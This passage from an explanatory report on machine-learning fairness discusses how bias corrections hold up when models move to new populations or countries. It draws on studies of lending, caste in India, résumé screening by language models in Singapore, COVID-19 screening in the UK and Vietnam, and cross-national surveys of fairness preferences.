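Ehyaei and colleagues assume that group sizes and base rates stay the same, so their audit would not cover the shift that raised B's acceptance rate from 40% to 55%. They tested the audit on applications for home-equity credit by drawing 1,000 records at a time, training a model and estimating its worst-case disparity. The estimate was usually higher than the disparity in the full dataset. This shows that the audit can allow for sampling error, but it was not tested on a new population.

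### Preparing a model for other populations

A developer can also try to make the model less sensitive to a shift. The aim in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) is to keep the overall acceptance rate steady when group sizes change. The lender's unconstrained model accepts 70% of A and 25% of B, or 47.5% of all applicants when the groups are equally large. If A made up 90% of applicants, the same model would accept 65.5% overall.

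Taturyan and colleagues train 30 models on versions of the data with different group mixes. They then average the models' predictions, choosing weights to keep the overall rate close to a target for every mix in a set range. When they trained on California and tested on 11 other states, their method stayed closer to the target than the alternatives. Its accuracy in those states was similar or better, but on the Adult data it lost more accuracy than other methods under demographic parity.

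The theory assumes that only group sizes change, which doesn't affect the gaps between groups. The extra protection therefore mainly helps institutions that need to plan how many people they will accept. Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that the real states also differed in other ways, which is why the overall rate still varied somewhat.

Another approach is to avoid features whose meaning changes between populations. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a flu model that uses body temperature, age and exposure to the virus. Clinicians measure temperature at some sites, while patients report their own at others, so a model that relies on temperature loses accuracy when it moves between sites. In simulations, dropping temperature kept accuracy stable but increased the gap in error rates between adults and children.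 Dropping temperature and also imposing equalized odds during training kept accuracy stable and the gap small.

Singh and colleagues' method requires a correct causal diagram that marks which features might shift. It also excludes cases where the location directly affects the outcome, such as a region with more flu for reasons the features don't capture. The researchers point out that no method can guarantee a fair and accurate model for an unseen population without some assumptions.

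### Re-tuning with local data

Once a model is in use, the institution can observe its new applicants long before it knows their outcomes. Asiaee and Aryan use these unlabelled data to adjust group thresholds. They offer two ways to estimate the new base rates, and one of them amounts to solving the acceptance-rate formula for p:

$$p = \frac{AR - FPR}{TPR - FPR}$$

In the new region, the lender notices that it accepts 55% of B. Using the old error rates, it calculates B's base rate as (0.55 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 60%. To correct the scores, it multiplies the odds of repayment in each of B's bands by the factor by which the whole group's odds rose, which is (0.6/0.4)/(0.3/0.7) = 3.5. In the middle band, odds of 0.3/0.7 become 1.5, or a 60% chance of repayment. The lender can now accept the high and middle bands in both groups. This rule accepts 70% of each group and is right 78% of the time,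 compared with 73.5% for the old rule in the new region.

Asiaee and Aryan tested the method on the Adult data after resampling the records to change the base rates for men and women. In one test, it cut the gap in acceptance rates from 18.9 to 1.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. The resampling guaranteed that their main assumption held, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work in a real new population. In a simulation, re-tuning for demographic parity raised the combined gap in true and false positive rates from 3 to about 15 points.

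Much of the full method's benefit may come from choosing new thresholds that equalise acceptance rates across groups. In the same simulation, doing this with the uncorrected scores left a gap of 2.3 points, compared with 2.0 for the full method, with equal accuracy. This step works for any kind of shift, provided the institution knows each applicant's group. In the simulation, about 500 people per group were enough to bring the gap under 5 points.

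The estimated base rates are less reliable because they depend on the old error rates. When half of B's repayers in the upper two bands dropped one band, the demographic-parity rule accepted only 33% of B. From that figure, the formula would give a base rate of about 17%, although 30% of B still repay. The lender would wrongly conclude that B had become a much worse risk.

The lender could discover the mistake once its loans came due, but only if it checked a band where the two explanations predict different repayment rates. In B's high band, both predict that about 55% of borrowers repay. In the middle band, the mistaken explanation predicts 17%, but 39% actually repay. The lender has this evidence only because its lottery gave loans to half of the people in that band.

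## Evidence from different countries and cultures

When the invented lender moved to a new region, it still compared group A with group B, and a loan recorded as repaid had still been repaid. Either could change in another country. The people who face discrimination there may belong to groups that the correction never covered, and the same entry in a record may mean something different. People there may also reject the definition of fairness that the correction enforces.

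The most direct test would be to correct a model in one country, use it unchanged in another and measure the disparities there. Such tests are rare. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, artificial résumés, opinion surveys and models that researchers trained on several countries' data together.

### Groups the correction never covered

Correcting a lending model for race and sex in the United States does not limit disparities by caste, the ranked social groups that many Indians are born into. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts, all with at least ten years' experience working with marginalised communities or on social justice. About 17% of Indians are Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, 8% are Adivasis, or indigenous people,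 and 14% are Muslims. The study did not test any models, so the interviews show where a correction might fail in India but not how often it does.

Proxies also differ between countries. American postcodes often reveal race because of past segregation, whereas many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. In India, surnames, traditional occupations and spending on beef and pork can reveal caste and religion. A developer who removed postcodes but kept occupations could therefore delete a proxy that is stronger in America and leave an Indian one in place. Some features change meaning within India. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a sign of wealth in a village but not in Mumbai. Another described Hijra communities, whose intersex and transgender members may share one home. A model built on the assumption that each household is a family may classify them as fraudulent.

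Paired tests of language models can measure such disparities. In *FairI Tales*, Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 85 Indian castes, religions, regional groups and tribes. In one task, the model read two versions of a story about a pickpocket, one with a Hindu and one with a Muslim, and chose the more plausible version. Across many tasks like this, the models linked marginalised groups such as Dalits more often with bad events than with good ones. Asking the models to give reasons did not always help. However, a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a consistent answer, and choosing between stories is quite different from deciding on a loan.

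The Singapore study, *Small Changes, Big Impact*, is closer to a real decision. The researchers wrote 100 résumés without names, each for a real local job advertisement. They then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women, which gave 4,000 versions without changing the qualifications. They tested 18 language models on these versions.

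With all the added details, the models could easily tell the groups apart. Their F1 scores, where 1 means no mistakes, were between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for sex. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from the list of languages alone. Its score for sex was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added and 0.98 with everything included. An employer that removed the activities, volunteering and hobbies but left the languages would therefore hide sex fairly well while still revealing ethnicity.

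The researchers then had the models compare each version with the same résumé without the added details, and separately score every résumé from 1 to 100. Chinese men came first on average in both tests, while Malay and Indian applicants tended to come last. In the direct comparisons, the gap in win rates between the best and worst groups averaged 6.5 percentage points, or 7.2 when the models also had to explain their choice. The effect of requiring explanations varied between models, and no test of its direction was significant. Explanations therefore did not reliably narrow the gap, but the study does not establish that they widened it.

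These results contrast with Gao and colleagues' American tests, in which most recent models showed no racial gap or preferred applicants with typically black names. A model could pass the American tests and still rank Malay applicants below equally qualified Chinese ones. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not prove that any particular model does both.

The added details were also deliberately stereotyped, and an employer might reasonably value some of them, such as membership of a robotics club, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In a further test on four models, the researchers changed only the languages, which none of the advertisements specified, and the version with a Chinese language won most often in every model. The sizes of the gaps show how models react to strong cues, not how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

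### Records that describe something else

Most corrections assume that each record describes one person and that the recorded outcome belongs to that person. Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees gave many examples from India where these assumptions fail. Women often borrow phones, so a phone's history may combine several people's activity. Men may answer household surveys on behalf of women, and the interviewer records the answers as the women's own. Some women borrowed money in male relatives' names to avoid bias in credit scoring, then repaid the loans themselves.

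Suppose 400 women and 600 men borrow, and 90% of the women and 70% of the men repay. If half of the women borrow under a male relative's name, the records show 200 women with a repayment rate of 90% and 800 men with a rate of 75%. The recorded gap is 15 points instead of 20, and half of the loans that women repaid are credited to men. Reweighing or relabelling these records would correct for the recorded gap instead of the actual one.

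Other people are missing from the data altogether. At the time of the interviews, half of India's population had no internet access, mainly women, rural communities and Adivasis. Lending apps judged people without a credit history by their phone use, and some popular apps treated it as a good sign if users called their parents every day or had more than 58 contacts. Using a group-specific threshold can help lenders accept more women, but the score would still be uninformative about someone who shares a phone.

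### COVID-19 screening in the UK and Vietnam

In *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024) studied models that cover two very different health systems. They trained the models to detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs, using data from four UK hospital groups and the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City. They aimed for equalized odds across the hospitals.

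They compared two corrections. One was adversarial debiasing, in which a second network is trained to predict the group from the first model's prediction. The other was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones, with rewards that here also favoured equal treatment of the hospitals. For comparison, they trained XGBoost and an ordinary neural network, the latter with and without the two features that differed most between the countries. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the five hospitals' false positive rates.

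| Model | Spread of false positive rates | False positive rate, all patients | False positive rate, Vietnam | AUC, Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, uncorrected | 0.246 | 24% | 83% | 0.723 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.227 | 23% | 77% | 0.757 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.204 | 28% | 76% | 0.781 |
| Neural network without breathing rate and temperature | 0.186 | 37% | 78% | 0.677 |
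| XGBoost, uncorrected | 0.264 | 21% | 84% | 0.836 |

With Vietnam included, adversarial debiasing reduced the spread by only 8%. *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported a similar relative reduction across the four UK hospital groups alone, from 0.053 to 0.048, or 9%. The two results therefore don't show that the method works between British hospitals but fails abroad. The initial spread was almost five times as large with Vietnam included, so a similar percentage reduction left a much larger spread.

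Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap more, but partly by levelling down. About 99% of the test patients were in the UK, so the figures for all patients are nearly the same as the UK figures. The false positive rate fell by about 7 points in Vietnam but rose by more than 4 in the UK, so roughly two fifths of the narrowing came from extra false alarms in the UK. But the model also detected slightly more of the COVID-19 cases overall, 83% instead of 81%.

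Removing breathing rate and temperature from the model gave the smallest spread, but nearly three quarters of the reduction came from extra false alarms in the UK, and the model became worse at ranking Vietnamese patients. A developer who compared models only by their spread would still choose this one.

The Vietnamese test set contained 364 patients, of whom only about 92 did not have COVID-19. The drop in their false positive rate under reinforcement learning amounts to about six people and could easily be chance. The rise in AUC from 0.723 to 0.781 is very unlikely to be chance. Still, uncorrected XGBoost ranked the Vietnamese patients better than either corrected network, though it had the most unequal error rates of the five models in the table.

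### Whether the country was the cause

The UK data came from emergency departments, where 4% to 12% of patients had COVID-19. The Vietnamese data came from intensive care in a specialist hospital for infectious diseases, which the authorities had designated for severe COVID-19, and 74.7% of the patients there had it. Asiaee and Aryan showed that a different base rate alone need not change the error rates, but the patients without COVID-19 also differed here. Many of those in the Vietnamese hospital had other serious infections such as pneumonia, which is harder to distinguish from COVID-19 than an injury is.

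A model moved from an emergency department to intensive care within the UK might have many of the same problems, and the study cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the ward. The difference between the wards may be smaller than it sounds, however. Yang and colleagues note that intensive care in poorer countries often admits people who are less ill, because it may be the only place that can give them oxygen or intravenous fluids.

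Differences in measurement probably contributed too. The researchers compared each feature between hospitals using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Between the UK hospitals and the Vietnamese one, it was 0.64 to 0.80 for breathing rate and temperature and below 0.5 for every other feature. The Vietnamese hospital used non-digital thermometers in the armpit, and its busy staff may not have counted breaths carefully unless a patient looked unwell. A network could have used the resulting differences to recognise the Vietnamese records and learned that most of those patients had COVID-19. This can only be part of the explanation, because the false positive rate in Vietnam was still 78% without the two features.

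The experiment also does not show what happens when a hospital imports a corrected model, because every model was trained on data that included Vietnamese patients (2.6% of the total).

In the earlier UK study, Yang and colleagues directly tested how a model transfers to new sites, although only within England. They trained the model on Oxford patients, corrected it for ethnicity and tested it on later patients in Oxford and in three other hospital groups.

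| Test location | Change in spread of true positive rates between ethnic groups | Change in spread of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | −42% | −6% |
| Portsmouth | −2% | 0% |
| Birmingham | −1% | −24% |
| Bedfordshire | −1% | −7% |

Most of the improvement in true positive rates disappeared outside Oxford, while the results for false positive rates were mixed. Some of the differences are surely noise, since Bedfordshire had only 144 patients with COVID-19 and 87% of all its patients were white, so the true positive rates for its other ethnic groups depend on very few people. Still, the test suggests that a correction can lose much of its effect when it is used elsewhere in the same country.

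### The same diagnosis, recorded in four ways

Countries can also use the same word for different outcomes. In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) built separate models for four populations in which depression was recorded differently. The sex gap in the table is the difference between women's and men's true positive rates for a logistic regression without bias correction. That model correctly identified a larger share of depression cases in women than in men.

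| Population | People | Evidence of depression | Share with depression | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adolescents at varying risk of maltreatment | 911 | Own report at age 18 | 40% | 41 points |
| French university students | 4,184 | Short questionnaire, then a medical assessment | 13% | Not significant |
| US general population | 36,259 | Score on a longer questionnaire | 9% | 17 points |
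| UK adults | 461,033 | Later hospital diagnosis or own report | 4% | 11 points |

Equal opportunity means something slightly different in each row. In the UK data, people with depression count as healthy if they never received a hospital diagnosis and did not report the condition. If men are less likely to seek help, a model could detect recorded depression equally well in both sexes and still miss a larger share of men than women who need treatment.

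The two American populations had very different sex gaps, but the gap in the general American population was fairly close to the British one. Age, recruitment and dataset size may matter as much as country. A developer who checks only whether a model comes from the right country could therefore miss larger differences.

### Quotas and other ideas of fairness

Even if the groups and records match, people may want a different rule. Nearly all of Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees brought up reservations, the quotas for marginalised groups that India's constitution allows. The quotas first covered Dalits and Adivasis and now also cover other groups, including women and people with disabilities. Depending on the policy, they reserve between 30% and 80% of places. Quotas are common in India, whereas the US Supreme Court has banned various kinds.

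A quota can conflict with demographic parity. Suppose a college has 100 places and reserves 25 of them for a group that makes up a quarter of the population but only 100 of the 1,000 applicants. If the other 75 places go to the other 900 applicants, the college accepts 25% of the reserved group and 8% of everyone else. Demographic parity would give the group 10 places. An American auditor would calculate an impact ratio of 0.33 and investigate, although the college had done what Indian policy required.

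In Indian university admissions, students rank their preferred courses, and a joint system assigns places across hundreds of programmes while respecting the quotas. A group threshold at one college therefore would not determine who gets a place elsewhere. Sambasivan and colleagues note that economists have studied such matching problems, but researchers on algorithmic fairness have largely ignored them.

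Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States about which fairness criteria they prefer. The researchers described four criteria: demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and "quantitative parity", which means selecting the same number of people from each group. Respondents then chose the criterion they thought best for hiring salespeople, giving employees an award and giving students an art prize.

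The choice can make a large difference. Suppose a company has 20 jobs, 80 male applicants and 20 female applicants, and can tell that 35 of the men and 15 of the women would be good at selling.

| Criterion | Men hired | Women hired | Most popular in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative parity | 10 | 10 | France |
| Demographic parity | 16 | 4 | None of the four |
| Equal opportunity | 14 | 6 | Japan, United States |
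| Equalized odds | 14 | 6 | China, depending on the scenario |

Respondents in all four countries found most of the criteria acceptable, but they differed over which one they liked best. Their answers varied more by country than by sex or religion, but did not divide into East and West. Japanese and American respondents were fairly similar, while French and American respondents differed clearly.

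The French result is the least certain. Sasaki and colleagues analysed only the 1,533 people who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly. This left 512 people in China, 496 in Japan, 284 in the United States and 241 in France. If every question had four options, as the published examples do, about 11% of people who guessed at random would have passed. If everyone who did not understand the criteria guessed, around 40% of the French sample and a third of the American one would have passed by guessing, compared with about an eighth in China and Japan.

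Sasaki and colleagues suggest that French respondents may have chosen quantitative parity because it is the easiest criterion to understand, or because it came first in the list. Their choice may also reflect French policies that aim to balance the numbers of men and women in employment.

Only 30% to 40% of respondents in each country chose the same criterion for all three scenarios. Many Japanese respondents picked "other" for the art prize, where the groups were students with and without artist parents, apparently because they thought parents should not matter at all. The survey is reasonable evidence that preferences differ between countries, but developers should not treat its results as national standards, especially for loans or medical care, which it did not cover.

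### Cultural dimensions

Some researchers try to explain such differences by broader cultural traits. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) asked 388 people to examine a loan model that accepted foreigners less often than citizens, with an impact ratio of 0.72. Participants could mark decisions as fair or unfair and suggest how much weight the model should give each feature. The researchers then compared participants using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which score each country on traits such as individualism.

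People from countries with high "uncertainty avoidance", meaning little tolerance for ambiguity, marked 7.4 decisions as unfair on average, compared with 4.5 for people from other countries. People from countries with low "indulgence", where society restrains desires more, also marked more decisions as unfair.

This is weak evidence about culture. Of the 388 participants, 345 came from Europe, and each was given their country's score regardless of their own attitudes. Nakao and colleagues also compared the high and low groups on three measures for each of the six dimensions. Chance alone would make about one of these 18 comparisons look significant, and five were significant. The two results for the number of unfair decisions would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but they may reflect other differences between the countries, such as income or experience with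 banks.

When the researchers combined the weights that people in each cultural group had suggested, every group's changes made the model fairer by the impact ratio, with new ratios between 0.79 and 0.89. People disagreed about how many decisions were unfair, but on average their changes moved the model in the same direction. Individuals were less reliable, because half of the 230 people who suggested changes would have made the ratio worse.

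### Reusing the method with local settings

A developer could reply that most of these failures come from the settings, not the methods. The reweighing formula works for any groups, whether American races or Indian castes. A bank could therefore reuse the method if it chose the groups, labels, criterion and thresholds again in each country.

The depression study supports this view. Dang and colleagues fitted five corrections separately to each population, for 32 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and model type. They ranked the results by a score that weighted accuracy more than equal opportunity. The researchers' own method, which sets thresholds by group, did best in 18 combinations, and reweighing did best in 12. Their method lowers the threshold only for groups with a true positive rate below that of the whole population. It therefore does not reduce any group's true positive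 rate, but it does produce more false positives in the groups whose thresholds it lowers.

No single model or correction was fairest everywhere, but one of the same two methods performed best in 30 of the 32 comparisons across three countries. The researchers had designed one of these methods, so this result calls for some caution. They also never trained a model on one population and tested it on another, so the results support reusing a method on a new population but not a trained model. Correcting for one attribute often worsened the disparity on another, so the choice of which groups to correct for in each place still matters.

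Local thresholds might also have helped in Vietnam. Yang and colleagues used one threshold for all five hospitals, aiming to detect 90% of COVID-19 cases. The uncorrected network detected 97% of cases in Vietnam, so a stricter threshold there could have reduced false alarms and still met the target. It would not have improved the model's ranking of patients; the hospital would need better measurements or more local training data for that.

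The Singapore researchers similarly think that other countries can reuse their test's design but should choose their own groups, cultural details and job advertisements, and check that local people recognise the details. In Singapore, volunteers who read the finished résumés identified the intended ethnicity every time and the intended sex almost every time.

Choosing settings locally requires information that may not exist. Sambasivan and colleagues found no large public dataset of Indian names that could help researchers infer caste or religion, and public data on jobs or education by group were often unavailable. Recording caste for an audit could also put people at risk. In France, Sasaki and colleagues did not ask about ethnicity because of legal restrictions, so they could not compare ethnic groups there. An institution without data on group membership cannot calculate group weights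 or group thresholds.

Sambasivan and colleagues also argue that adapting a model's fairness measures to India can be "window dressing" if the people affected cannot influence the model or challenge its decisions. Interviewees described welfare systems in which automation had replaced the local officials who used to sort out mistakes. If a payment stops, the recipient may not know whom to ask. Equal error rates between castes would not solve that problem, although they might reduce the number of people who face it.

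Local data can also be unrepresentative of the local population. Police in eight Indian states used a facial recognition service whose developers had tried to reduce its bias by retraining a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars. The stars were overwhelmingly light-skinned and conventionally attractive, unlike much of the population the police would use the system on.
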